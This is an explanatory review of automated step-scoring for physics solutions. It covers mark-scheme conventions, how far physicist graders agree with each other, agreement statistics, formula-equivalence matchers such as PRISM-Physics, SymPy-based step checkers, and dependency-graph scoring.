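# Automated step-scoring of physics solutions and its agreement with physicist graders

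## Partial credit in physics and how agreement with graders is measured

To solve a physics problem in writing, the solver chooses a physical principle, writes it as an equation, works through the algebra and arrives at a number or a formula. Physicists usually grade these steps as well as the final answer. They award partial credit, meaning marks between zero and full, for correct steps in an incomplete or wrong solution.

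Automated step-scoring means having a computer award those marks. Some programs test whether the formulas in a submitted solution are equivalent to those in a reference solution worked out in advance. Others count how many changes would turn a submitted formula into the correct one. Many recent projects give the solution and marking instructions to a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind ChatGPT. The solutions may come from students sitting an exam or from LLMs that researchers are testing on physics.

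People judge every automated scoring method by comparing its marks with a physicist's. The result depends on the physicist's grading conventions and on how closely another physicist's marks would match, both of which vary more than an outsider might expect.

### Mark schemes and their conventions

The basic reason for marking steps is that the final answer can mislead. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, point out that a student can reach a correct answer for the wrong reason or a wrong answer by a sound method. Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, add that writing out their reasoning gives students practice at it and shows the instructor where they went wrong, and that setting out an argument so others can check it is part of doing physics.

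To mark steps consistently, graders use a mark scheme (or rubric), a list of criteria each worth stated marks. A typical one is Cambridge International's *Physics 9702/21 Paper 2 AS Level Structured Questions May/June 2023 Mark Scheme* (2023), for a pre-university exam paper worth 60 marks. It has four kinds of mark:

- B marks are independent. The examiner awards one if the point appears in the answer, whatever happens elsewhere.
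- M marks are for method. The point must appear explicitly, and a candidate who misses an M mark also loses the A mark that depends on it.
- C marks are "compensatory". The examiner can award one for an equation that the candidate never wrote down, if the later working shows that the candidate knew it.
- A marks are for answers.

Cambridge International also tells examiners to mark positively, so they add marks for what is right and never subtract them for errors. A candidate who leaves out the unit or gives the wrong one normally loses the final mark of a calculation. If a candidate makes a correct statement and then contradicts it in the same part of the question, the statement earns no marks.

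Under the rule of error carried forward, the grader penalises a mistake once and judges later steps as if the wrong value were right. In one pair of questions on the Cambridge paper, the candidate first finds a change in gravitational potential energy, 0.30 N × 0.090 m = 0.027 J, for two marks. The next question, worth three marks, subtracts this from 0.044 J to get 0.017 J of kinetic energy, which gives a speed of 1.1 m/s. Suppose a candidate writes the right formula for the first question but multiplies wrongly and gets 0.037 J. She loses one mark. She then finds 0.007 J of kinetic energy and a speed of 0.68 m/s. That speed is wrong, but she made no new mistake, so the examiner gives her all three marks, for a total of four out of five. Without the rule she would have two. A program that only compares each number with the reference solution would mark every number after the slip as wrong.

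Many problems also have more than one correct route. For that same speed, the Cambridge scheme gives a second solution under the word "or", in which the candidate first finds the speed at a different point and then applies v² = u² + 2as. Each route has its own three marks. No scheme can list every route. Graders who follow the University of Minnesota guide keep a list of the approaches and errors they meet. When they see a new one, they give it a reasonable number of points compared with the others and add it to the list, so that the next student who does the same thing gets the same mark.

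Mok, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education*, used schemes that attach marks to particular lines of working. Their 14-mark scheme for the electric field near a charged line gives one mark for using Coulomb's law and three marks for setting up each of two integrals. They chose this format because physics exams commonly use it and because it is simpler to apply than a list of general criteria. Other schemes rate skills, such as choosing the right principle, across the whole solution. This leaves more to the grader's judgement, which can have a large effect on agreement.

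### Right answers with faulty or missing working

Grading conventions differ most over solutions that have a correct final answer but at least one false step. These solutions matter for automated scoring because checking only the final answer cannot reveal the error.

Cambridge International gives full credit for a correct answer to a calculation, even if the working is wrong or absent, unless the question asks candidates to show their working. If an automated step-scorer correctly identifies a wrong step in such a solution and withholds a mark, its score will differ from the official mark, and a comparison with official marks would count the difference as the scorer's error.

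University teachers follow no single rule for partial credit. Henderson and colleagues showed 30 physics faculty in Minnesota two student solutions to a problem about a stone whirling on a string. Both reached the correct force. One was detailed but contained two mistakes that cancelled out, which the researchers had marked with boxes. The other was a few lines of equations with no explanation. Nearly the same equations appeared in the detailed solution, so the second student might have made the same mistakes without showing them. Twelve instructors scored the detailed solution higher, 13 scored the brief one higher, and five scored them equally.

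Henderson and colleagues explain the split through what they call the burden of proof. Some instructors put the burden on the student and give credit only for understanding visible on the page, while others put it on themselves and deduct marks only when they can point to a definite mistake. In a closer analysis of six interviews, five instructors put the burden on themselves. Scores for the bare solution ranged from 4 to 10 out of 10.

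Teaching assistants, who do much of the marking at large universities, tend to favour the bare solution. Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016), in *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, gave the same two solutions to 43 of them. When the assistants imagined marking a quiz, the bare solution averaged 8.3 out of 10 and the detailed one 7.1. For homework the averages were 7.1 and 6.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The same person may therefore mark the same solution differently for a quiz than for homework. *Graduate teaching assistants use different criteria when grading introductory physics* (2017) reports a related exercise with 15 teaching assistants, in which marks varied most for the bare solution.

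Anyone who writes instructions for an LLM grader (a language model told to mark a solution) has to settle this question, because otherwise the model and the physicist may follow different rules.

### Total marks, criteria and the first false step

Grading can mean three different jobs that are easy to confuse. A grader can give the whole solution a total mark, decide criterion by criterion which marks the solution earned, or look for the first false step.

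The total score, the marks for each criterion and the position of the first error can lead to different judgements of the same work. The candidate who slipped in her multiplication scored four out of five, losing only the answer mark in the first question. The multiplication was her first false step and came early, so somebody who knew only its position might guess that she did badly. Two graders could also both give her four out of five but disagree about which mark she lost, and she would then get different feedback from each.

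In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) worked with step-numbered solutions that LLMs wrote to very hard physics questions. They define the first false step as the first one that asserts something untrue about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier steps. Neither an abandoned approach nor a plausible claim without a proof counts as an error, but applying a law incorrectly does, even in an approach that is later abandoned. They record the first false step instead of the most damaging one because deciding which mistake did the damage requires a further, less reliable judgment.

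A step score is any score built from judgements on the intermediate steps of a solution. Those judgements can be about whether the solution meets set criteria or about which steps are false. Good total scores are only weak evidence that a program can make either kind of judgement.

### The measures

Suppose a machine gives n solutions marks a₁ to aₙ, with average ā, and a physicist gives the same solutions marks h₁ to hₙ, with average h̄.

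The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²]

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both graders put the solutions in the same order.

Bias is the average of aᵢ − hᵢ, so a positive value means the machine gives higher marks on average. The mean absolute difference (MAD) is the average of |aᵢ − hᵢ|. Researchers often give both as percentages of the maximum mark. Exact agreement is the share of solutions, criteria or steps on which the two graders make the same decision.

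Some exact agreement comes about by chance, especially when nearly everything falls into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned marks at random while keeping their own overall proportions. When testing their annotation rules, Yeadon and colleagues asked people to rate whether each solution was coherent, and 92.2% of the answers fell into a single category. Two people choosing that category at random at the same rate would agree at least 85% of the time (0.922² ≈ 0.85). The researchers dropped the question because the answers carried almost no information. The simplest form of kappa treats a one-mark disagreement the same as a ten-mark one, so it suits yes-or-no criteria better than long mark scales.

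The intraclass correlation (ICC) works for any number of graders. In the version that matters here it is a ratio of variances:

ICC = V(solutions) / [V(solutions) + V(graders) + V(remainder)]

V(solutions) is how much the solutions truly differ in quality, V(graders) is how much graders differ in overall strictness, and V(remainder) is the disagreement left over. By a common convention, values below 0.50 are poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good and above 0.90 excellent.

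One number is never enough to describe how well a grader agrees with a physicist. In an invented example, a physicist gives five solutions 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 marks out of 10. Grader A gives each solution 2 marks more than the physicist. Grader B gives the same average as the physicist but scores two solutions 2 marks too high and two others 2 marks too low.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks awarded | 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 3, 1, 6, 4, 8 |
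| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Bias | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| MAD | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Exact agreement | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| ICC | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Grader A's marks correlate perfectly with the physicist's, but every one is two marks too high. With a pass mark of 5, the physicist passes two students and Grader A passes four. Grader B has no bias but puts solutions in the wrong order. The two graders have almost the same ICC despite their different faults, and A's would be far easier to fix, by subtracting two from every mark. Correlation is the relevant figure for ranking students, while bias and MAD matter more for deciding who passes.

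### How closely physicists agree with one another

An automated grader cannot agree with every physicist when physicists disagree with each other, so agreement among human graders limits how much agreement we can expect from a machine. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) measured human agreement in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, using 20 handwritten exam responses to a problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. Four experienced instructors marked the responses independently after practising together on other responses.

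The graders marked the first ten responses with a holistic rubric, rating six skills from 0 to 3 across the whole solution. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.88. They marked the other ten with a checklist that tied marks to specific steps and results in each part of the problem, and the ICC was 0.94. The difference was larger among responses of middling quality, where the ICC was 0.28 with the holistic rubric and 0.89 with the checklist.

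In the marks that Tang and colleagues publish for the first ten responses, two instructors marking the same response differed by an average of 2.0 marks out of 18, or 11%, despite an ICC of 0.88. They describe the ICC as the reliability of the average of all the raters, but recalculating it from those marks gives 0.88 for a single instructor and about 0.97 for an average of four.

The figure of 0.28 should also be interpreted cautiously. It is based on three responses, apparently those with average marks of 11.5, 13.5 and 14.25, since their marks reproduce it. These responses were close in quality, so V(solutions) was small, which made the ratio low. But the instructors did disagree, with one averaging 14.7 marks over the three responses and another 10.7, a bigger gap than between any two responses' average marks.

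The checklist probably contributed to the improvement, but the design cannot separate its effect from those of other changes. The instructors had already marked one set of ten responses before they used the checklist on a different ten. Three responses in the second set received full marks from every instructor, compared with one in the first. The results for individual criteria are more informative about where physicists disagree. With the holistic rubric, the instructors agreed closely on whether a student recognised motion under constant acceleration (0.93), but much less on whether the student identified the principles in use (0.44) or carried out the mathematics properly (0.41). Even with the checklist, agreement on one of the four problem-solving criteria reached only 0.60.

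Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mark the same images. Adding it as a fifth grader hardly changed the ICC in the first round, from 0.88 to 0.89. This is a weak test, because four humans who agree will keep the ICC high whatever marks the fifth grader gives. A more direct comparison, using the published marks, shows that GPT-4o differed from an individual instructor by 1.7 marks on average, slightly less than the instructors differed from each other. It was also slightly generous, marking 0.9 above the instructors' average.

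In the second round, when the researchers showed GPT-4o one example of a full-mark solution, agreement on middling responses fell to ICCs between −0.09 and 0.14. One response that averaged 14.5 marks from the instructors averaged between 3 and 6 from the model, depending on a setting that controls randomness. Without the example, the ICCs for middling responses stayed between 0.77 and 0.90. Tang and colleagues suggest that the perfect example biased the model towards complete correctness. The overall ICC was still as high as 0.92 under one of the settings that produced poor agreement on middling responses. Since marking those responses is mostly a matter of partial credit, the overall ICC is a poor measure of agreement on partial credit.

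Human graders also differ on solutions that come from machines, where handwriting is no excuse. Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, collected 600 LLM solutions to six mechanics problems from the German Physics Olympiad. A physics graduate student marked all of them with the official schemes, and an experienced teacher independently marked 60, ten for each problem. The MAD between them depended heavily on the problem:

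| Problem | MAD between the two graders |
|---|---|
| Pulling a sled | 4.5% |
| Insect hunting (Doppler effect) | 5.0% |
| Fall on an exoplanet | 6.0% |
| Capsizing iceberg | 6.2% |
| Rocket launches and satellites | 12.1% |
| Helicopter on Mars | 15.2% |

On the ten-mark helicopter problem, that is a gap of about a mark and a half. Tschisgale and colleagues consider these discrepancies generally not substantial. This seems fair for comparing the average performance of models, because gaps in both directions partly cancel over many solutions, but 15% is a lot when marking one student's paper. The researchers do not give the bias between the two graders, so we cannot tell whether one was consistently stricter.

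Agreement falls much further when annotators have to locate an error. Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators read the same 18 LLM solutions after a training video and worked examples. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct 93.0% of the time, and on whether the solution contained an error 85.9% of the time. They agreed on the exact step where the first error occurred only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% when neighbouring steps counted as a match.

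Exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement when the annotators discussed their results. If a solution tries out an idea in step 4 and relies on it in step 6, readers can reasonably differ about where the idea was adopted. The pilot is small, and the researchers tightened their rule on exploration afterwards, so later annotators may have agreed more often. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect a program to name the same step as one physicist 90% of the time when another physicist does so less than half the time. A label that several experts have discussed and agreed on is a fairer target. The labels in the main experiment by Yeadon and colleagues only partly fit that description. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two LLMs debated all of them, and the lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which source had proposed which label.

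### Choosing the human mark to compare with

These comparisons can obtain the human mark in two ways. One is independent double marking, in which two physicists mark the same solution without seeing each other's marks. The gap between their marks measures human disagreement directly, and one can compare it with the gap between the machine's mark and each of theirs.

Exam bodies more often moderate their marks. In the Indian exams that Pathak and colleagues studied, one examiner marked each question and a second checked the marking before release. The examiners reconsidered and settled any mark that raised a concern, and students could query the result afterwards. This process probably removes many of the slips that a single tired examiner would make, which makes the official mark a better reference. But because the second examiner started from the first one's marking, it doesn't measure how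 much the two would have disagreed if they had marked independently.

This makes results against official marks hard to interpret. A program with a MAD of 6% from moderated marks would agree with them slightly less closely than the two German graders agreed with each other on the sled problem, but far more closely than they did on the helicopter problem. Without a second independent mark on the same papers, we cannot tell which comparison applies.

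The German study combined both methods. After marking 60 solutions independently, the two graders discussed their notable differences until they reached consensus, and the graduate student then revised his marks on the other 540 to fit. The published MADs were calculated from the marks given before this discussion. The later analyses use the revised marks, which are probably more consistent, though nobody measured by how much.

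Random error in the human marks also limits how high the correlation can be. By a standard result in test theory, if a single grader's marks have a reliability of 0.88, even a machine that gave every response its ideal mark would correlate with that grader at only about √0.88, or 0.94. Averaging several independent graders raises this limit, and it also makes the machine's marks appear closer to the human ones. In Tang and colleagues' first round, GPT-4o's marks differed from an individual instructor's by 1.7 on average, but from the average of the four instructors by only 1.4. The instructors' own gap of 2.0 marks is between individuals, so the fair comparison is with 1.7.

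## Checking whether an intermediate formula matches the reference

The most direct way to automate step marks is to look for each formula from the reference solution in the submitted one. Solvers write the same formula in many ways, so the program has to test whether two expressions are symbolically equivalent, meaning that they have the same value for all permitted values of their variables. The program applies the same test to every solution, which removes differences in strictness between graders. But it can only credit work written as formulas, and it makes mistakes that no physicist would make.

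### From a line of text to a verdict

Suppose the reference solution contains Coulomb's law for the force between two charges, F = kQq/r², and a solver writes 4πε₀r²F = q₁q₂. These are the same law, because k is shorthand for 1/(4πε₀). A typical checker works through six stages to find this out:

1. **Extraction.** The program finds the formula in the surrounding prose. LLMs usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, with dollar signs at each end, so here it picks out `4\pi\varepsilon_0 r^2 F = q_1 q_2`.
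2. **Parsing.** LaTeX describes how a formula looks, so the program has to work out what it means. It builds an expression tree, with operators at the branches and symbols and numbers at the leaves. It must recognise, for example, that Qq is a product of two charges and not one symbol with a two-letter name.
3. **Renaming.** The solver's q₁ and q₂ become Q and q, which gives 4πε₀r²F = Qq.
4. **Substitution.** The program replaces k in the reference with 1/(4πε₀), which gives F = Qq/(4πε₀r²).
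5. **Simplification.** Solving the submitted equation for F also gives F = Qq/(4πε₀r²). The difference between the two right-hand sides simplifies to zero, so the formulas match.
6. **Numerical testing.** If the algebra settles nothing, the program inserts random numbers. With charges of 3 C and 4 C at a distance of 2 m, both equations give 2.70 × 10¹⁰ N. A solver who forgot to square r would get 5.39 × 10¹⁰ N.

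Getting through the parsing stage says nothing about whether a formula is right, since F = m/a parses as easily as F = ma.

Stage 5 had to solve for F because equations need a different test from expressions. The program can compare two expressions, such as kQq/r² and Qq/(4πε₀r²), by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is zero. This test can fail for equations, because an equation still holds after the solver rearranges it or multiplies both sides by the same quantity. For example, moving everything to one side turns the two versions of Coulomb's law into F − Qq/(4πε₀r²) and 4πε₀r²F − Qq. Subtracting these does not give zero, because the second is 4πε₀r² times the first, but the two equations have the same solutions as long as r is not zero.

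Simplification can also fail on forms that a physicist would call identical. Kepler's third law gives the period of an orbit as T = 2π√(a³/GM), or equivalently T = 2πa√(a/GM), provided a is not negative. A physicist knows that a is the size of an orbit, but an algebra program without that information has to treat the forms as different. Mathematicians have also proved that no procedure can recognise every expression equal to zero once functions such as sine and absolute value are allowed. Numerical testing avoids many of these problems. A single clear disagreement shows that two formulas differ, and repeated agreement is strong evidence, though not proof, that they match.

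### The matcher in PRISM-Physics

*PRISM-PHYSICS* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a matcher that relies on numerical testing and uses no language model. It was built for a benchmark in which a program scores LLMs' solutions to problems from a book of US PhD qualifying exams. The matcher compares every reference formula with every formula in the submitted solution.

The formula checker's input is unusually clean. An LLM rewrote the problems beforehand to define every variable. The solving models are instructed to put one formula in each block, omit punctuation at the end, use a special command for units and introduce as few new variables as possible. Students' handwritten papers are not prepared this way.

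For each pair of formulas, the matcher first replaces constants with standard forms or numbers, along with any values given in the problem. This takes care of k and 1/(4πε₀), and the same stage converts units, so that 50 Hz matches 50 s⁻¹. It then runs a series of trials. In each trial it picks one variable at random as the target, gives every other variable a random value between 2 and 20, and solves both equations for the target. There are three possible outcomes:

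- If the solutions agree to within one part in a million, the trial counts in favour of a match.
- If the solutions differ in value or in number, the trial counts against a match, and one such trial is enough to reject the pair.
- If neither equation has a solution, the trial does not count.

The program continues until it has ten usable trials or has run forty. With fewer than ten usable trials it rejects the pair.

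Zhao and colleagues use the equations x = A₀ + A₁t²δ and x = A₀ + 2A₁t²δ, where δ is about 10⁻⁸, to explain why the variable being solved for changes between trials. The last term is so small that solving for x gives results within the tolerance of each other, while solving for A₁ gives results that differ by a factor of two. A single trial would miss the error about half the time, but ten trials would miss it only about once in a thousand.

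The published procedure uses positive test values because most quantities in physics problems are positive, and negative values would make it reject pairs like the two forms of Kepler's law. But the target variable can still be negative. Physicists use v² = 2gh and v = √(2gh) interchangeably for the speed of a falling object, but the first has two solutions for v and the second has one, so the procedure would reject the pair. The software may discard negative solutions, but the published algorithm does not include that step.

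The settings can also cause the program to accept a wrong formula. In special relativity, two velocities along the same line combine as w = (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), while everyday mechanics uses w = u + v. If the program replaces c with 3 × 10⁸ m/s and draws the speeds from between 2 and 20 m/s, the two formulas differ by less than one part in 10¹⁴. Changing the target or running more trials doesn't help here. A solver who ignored relativity would get credit for this step.

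The algorithm also has no rule for equations that are true for all values. One published sample problem has 24 reference formulas, including ∫sin θ dθ = 2 (with θ running from 0 to π), which leaves no variable to solve for. Nineteen of the 24 contain derivatives, integrals, vectors or delta functions (idealised spikes at a point), so a matcher that handled only ordinary algebra would miss most of that solution.

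Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the matcher alone. They compared the finished scores with experts' marks, and those scores also depend on how the program turns matches into marks. A matcher that missed many formulas could still produce reasonable scores if the scoring rule made up for the misses, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often the matcher is right.

### Where matching breaks down

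Zhao and colleagues found three recurring kinds of failure in their own scorer: formulas that are equivalent only in the context of the problem, answers in words, and LaTeX that the parser misreads, especially integrals and vector notation. In practice, small differences in writing are enough to cause trouble:

- **Reordered symbols.** A program that compares text treats mgh and mhg as different. Parsing fixes this for ordinary quantities, but in quantum mechanics the order of position and momentum operators matters, since x̂p̂ − p̂x̂ = iħ. A test that replaces the operators with numbers would wrongly accept x̂p̂ for p̂x̂.
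- **Dummy indices.** Σᵢmᵢvᵢ and Σⱼmⱼvⱼ both mean the total momentum, because i and j only count the particles. A program that treats the letters as variables will find a difference.
- **Text in the answer.** One PRISM-Physics problem asks for the largest exponent n that allows a stable orbit, and its reference answer is "ans = n < 3". That is a sentence squeezed into symbols, and a test that solves equations has nothing to work with.
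- **Undeclared notation.** In a problem on damped oscillation, the reference uses the mass m, the spring constant K and the damping coefficient R. An LLM defined 2γ = R/m and ω₀² = K/m and continued with γ and ω₀. The matcher takes its substitutions from the problem, so it would treat γ and ω₀ as unrelated new variables. This LLM had already written the equation in the original symbols, so it probably lost little. A solver who started with γ and ω₀ could lose the mark.

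Programs can mishandle units even when they check only final answers. In *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that existing checkers could fail to match 600 nm with 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m. They assembled more than 2,000 pairs of answers, focused on unit conversion and simplification. GPT-4o wrote the variants, and people reviewed them. A rule-based checker judged 38.6% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers passed the pairs it rejected to a small language model trained on similar pairs, accuracy rose to 95.9%.

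These figures come from cases picked to be difficult, so they don't measure how often rules fail on ordinary answers. The lower figure is also strange, because the paper counts about 48% of the pairs as not equivalent, so a program that rejected every pair would have been more accurate than the rules. If that figure covers the whole set, the rule-based checker must have accepted many wrong answers as well as rejecting right ones.

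The standard for a correct answer was also lenient. In an example about light passing through a slit, the instructions that Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o list a bare "600" or "0.6" as acceptable forms of 0.6 × 10⁻⁶. Either would normally lose a mark under the Cambridge scheme. Another example gives 455199.4 as a form of 10⁶/(2 ln 3), but the correct value is 455119.6. The human reviewers may have removed such slips from the finished set, but a checker trained to accept bare numbers will be more lenient than many mark schemes.

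The slit experiment also shows how approximations can cause trouble for a checker. The wavelength is exactly ax/√(x² + L²), where a is the slit width, L is the distance to the screen and x is the distance from the central bright band to the first dark one. Physicists write ax/L, because x is much smaller than L. With the experiment's values of 4.5 mm for x and 1.5 m for L, the two formulas differ by 4.5 parts in a million, too little for any grader to care about. But the PRISM-Physics matcher allows a difference of only one part in a million, so it would reject the approximation even with these values. With random values of 10 for both x and L, the formulas differ by 41%. A checker could use a looser tolerance or test only values in the right range, but someone would first have to tell it which approximations each problem allows.

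Any mistake in the reference also carries over to the matcher's grading. The PRISM-Physics sample with 24 formulas concerns a radial electric field of strength Ae^(−br)/r. The reference correctly gives the field's divergence as Ae^(−br)/r² − Abe^(−br)/r, but two formulas later gives it as −Abe^(−br)/r² + 4πAδ(**r**), which would be right for a field of strength Ae^(−br)/r². The reference answer for the charge density follows from the wrong version, so a correct solution to the printed problem would not match it. The LLM that reviewed the rewritten problems evidently missed the contradiction.

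### Checking steps without a reference formula

Some checkers test whether each step of a solution follows from the ones before it, instead of relying on a reference. This works well for solutions that take an unexpected route, and it allows a checker to recognise correct work after a mistake.

In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used an LLM with SymPy, a Python library for algebra and calculus, to check the steps of a solution. They tested it on TPBench, which has 57 theoretical physics problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. The LLM divides a solution into numbered steps, writes a short SymPy program for each calculation, runs it and compares the output with the result in the solution. If the program crashes, the LLM rewrites it. It then gives the whole solution a score of 0 or 1.

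In one published example, a solution about the distribution of galaxies' dark-matter halos contained an integral that was too large by a factor of σ, the spread of the matter density. SymPy gave the correct value, and the LLM marked the step wrong. The LLM then rederived the next line from the wrong value and judged that line algebraically consistent, similar to how an examiner allows for an error carried forward. The solution still scored 0 because the scale doesn't allow partial credit.

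The same example shows that running code does not guarantee a real check. As printed, the solution's final formula contains 1 + erfc(y), where the algebra requires 1 + erf(y), a different function. The LLM marked the step correct. The difference may be a misprint in the paper, but the LLM's program could not have caught it because it only printed the simplified formula, with erf, without deriving it from the previous line. On average the LLM found 8.2 steps in a solution and ran code for 83% of them, but these figures don't measure how many of the programs could have exposed an error.

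Gao and colleagues used the checker to choose the best of 50 attempts at each problem. The table shows the number of problems solved, converted from their percentages. In "plain LLM check", the same model judged each solution without SymPy. "Majority vote" takes the most common answer, and "perfect choice" counts the problems for which at least one of the 50 attempts was right.

| Model and problem level | Plain LLM check | Majority vote | SymPy checker | Perfect choice |
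|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 (14 problems) | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 (11 problems) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| o4-mini-high, level 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| o4-mini-high, level 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The SymPy checker clearly beat the plain check, with 39 successes to 25 across the six rows, but it beat majority vote by only five on the same 25 problems attempted by three models. The comparison with the plain check also doesn't show how much SymPy itself helped, because the plain check did not go through the solution step by step. Gao and colleagues credit both SymPy and the step-by-step checking. Choosing a solution with the right final answer is also easier than marking its steps.

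Gao and colleagues report that the checker cannot verify general manipulations of tensors, which general relativity depends on, or the path integrals of quantum field theory, and that it only partly handles approximations. It sometimes penalised correct steps of this kind because it couldn't verify them, and this problem will be worst for the most advanced work.

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates checking the calculation from judging the physics. A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores individual steps. The solving model must write each step in a fixed format, choosing from more than 120 permitted operations and listing the earlier quantities it uses. A conventional program then checks that the step fits the format, that its result matches a recalculation to within one part in 100,000, and that the units agree. Steps that fail are discarded,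 and the PRM scores the rest on whether they apply a suitable principle to the right quantities.

Suppose a 2 kg cart speeds up from 3 m/s to 11 m/s and the problem asks for its initial kinetic energy. The answer is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 J. A solver who uses 11 m/s gets 121 J, with correct arithmetic and units, so the step passes the calculation check. To train the PRM to catch such mistakes, Zi and colleagues took correct steps, swapped in another formula or another quantity with the same units, and recalculated the result so that the altered step would pass the check. They made 140,000 altered steps to accompany 140,000 correct ones.

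The main tests of the system used mathematics problems. ProcessBench asks a model to find the earliest error in a maths solution, and its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. The process reward model (PRM) alone averaged 68.8, and adding the calculation check raised this to 74.2. The best rival scored 73.5. That 0.7-point lead is too small to rely on, because the paper's text and its results table disagree by about a point on two of the four problem sets, but the 5.4-point gain from adding the check is much larger. After further training on physics and chemistry, the check improved the average result on science questions by 3.6 points.

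In a smaller comparison on 100 longer maths problems, a system that ran ordinary Python code carried out faulty reasoning without an error message in 21% of cases, compared with 5% for the full system. However, calculations are guaranteed to be correct only for operations that the program covers. Zi and colleagues say that the savings in computation are smaller in geometry, and that the fixed format may not suit engineering problems with unstated assumptions. Students do not write in this format, so someone would have to translate their work into it before this kind of check could be used to mark an exam.

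## Turning matched formulas into a score

Once a program has found which reference formulas appear in a solution, the simplest scoring rule is strict matching, which gives a mark equal to the fraction of reference formulas found.

Suppose a problem asks for the speed of a stone dropped from height h, and the reference solution has four formulas: Eₚ = mgh, Eₖ = ½mv², mgh = ½mv² and v = √(2gh). A solver who does the algebra in her head and writes only v = √(2gh) gets 25%, as does one who reaches the same answer from v² = u² + 2as. A third solver who writes down the two energy formulas but can't see how to connect them gets 50%, twice the score of either solver who found the answer.

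One alternative is to find the last reference formula that matches and give credit for everything before it. Both correct solvers then get 100%. But this "prefix" rule also gives credit for earlier formulas that are unrelated to the matched one.

### From a worked solution to a dependency graph

PRISM-Physics, the benchmark whose formula matcher the previous section described, replaces the list of reference formulas with a dependency graph. Arrows in the graph run from each formula to those derived from it and never form a loop. For the falling stone, the two energy formulas point to mgh = ½mv², which points to v = √(2gh).

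An LLM builds each graph from the worked solution. Zhao and colleagues instruct it to pick out the "core formulas", those that represent significant progress, and copy them without changes. The LLM lists the earlier formulas that each one directly depends on. If A leads to B and B leads to C, it draws no separate arrow from A to C. Every formula must lead to at least one final answer, because the instructions require that a correct final answer earn full marks.

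A conventional program first checks that the graph obeys these rules. An LLM then checks it using a second prompt, written as if to a professor reviewing an assistant's work. A graph that fails goes back with an explanation, for another attempt. Zhao and colleagues don't describe any review of the graphs by physicists.

To score a solution, the program gives credit for every matched formula and for all its ancestors, meaning every formula from which a path of arrows leads to it. If M is the set of matched formulas, Anc(M) is the set of their ancestors and N is the number of formulas in the graph, then:

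Score = (number of formulas in M or Anc(M)) / N

Zhao and colleagues call this ancestor-closure scoring. They reason that the later formula logically requires the earlier ones, so a solver who has the later one must have had them too.

An abstract example is a graph of five formulas with two branches. Formula 3 follows from formula 1, formula 4 follows from formula 2, and the final answer, formula 5, depends on both 3 and 4.

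| Formulas the solver writes | Strict matching | Prefix rule | Ancestor closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 only | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 only | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 3 and 4 | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 only | 20% | 100% | 100% |

A solver who wrote only formula 3 and one who wrote only formula 4 have each completed one branch. Ancestor closure gives them the same mark, while the prefix rule gives them different marks because the reference happens to list one branch's result before the other's.

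Each formula counts equally, so the score also depends on how finely the LLM divides the solution. In the published sample with 24 formulas, a problem about a charge distribution, ∫dφ = 2π counts as much as Gauss's law, the physical principle behind the problem. Seven of the 24 formulas are steps in calculating one derivative. Another repeats the electric field given in the question, so a solver can earn 1/24 of the score by copying it.

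### What the optimality theorem proves

Zhao and colleagues say that they prove the optimality of both the graph and the scoring rule. The proof starts from the idea that some formulas justify others. A set of matched formulas justifies formula B if writing B out as well would bring the solver no closer to the answer. There are two assumptions:

- **One formula is enough.** Whenever a set of formulas justifies another formula, a single member of that set would do so alone.
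- **The order is consistent.** A prerequisite always comes before the formulas that depend on it in the reference solution.

As printed, the first assumption has the arrows in the wrong direction. Under it, an arrow runs from A to B when matching A justifies B, and the second assumption places A earlier in the solution. Credit would then flow forwards, from a starting principle to the answer. But the remark underneath and the scoring algorithm both pass credit backwards, which is clearly what was intended. The sample graph also rules out the forward reading, because its charge density depends on two formulas together.

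The first theorem shows a one-to-one correspondence between graphs and sets of justifications that meet these assumptions, so each graph contains exactly the same information as its set.

Zhao and colleagues call a scoring rule admissible if it credits every matched formula, the prerequisites of every credited formula, and nothing else. Their second theorem is that ancestor closure is the only admissible rule. The proof is short because the first two conditions require crediting the matched formulas and all their ancestors, and the third forbids crediting anything more.

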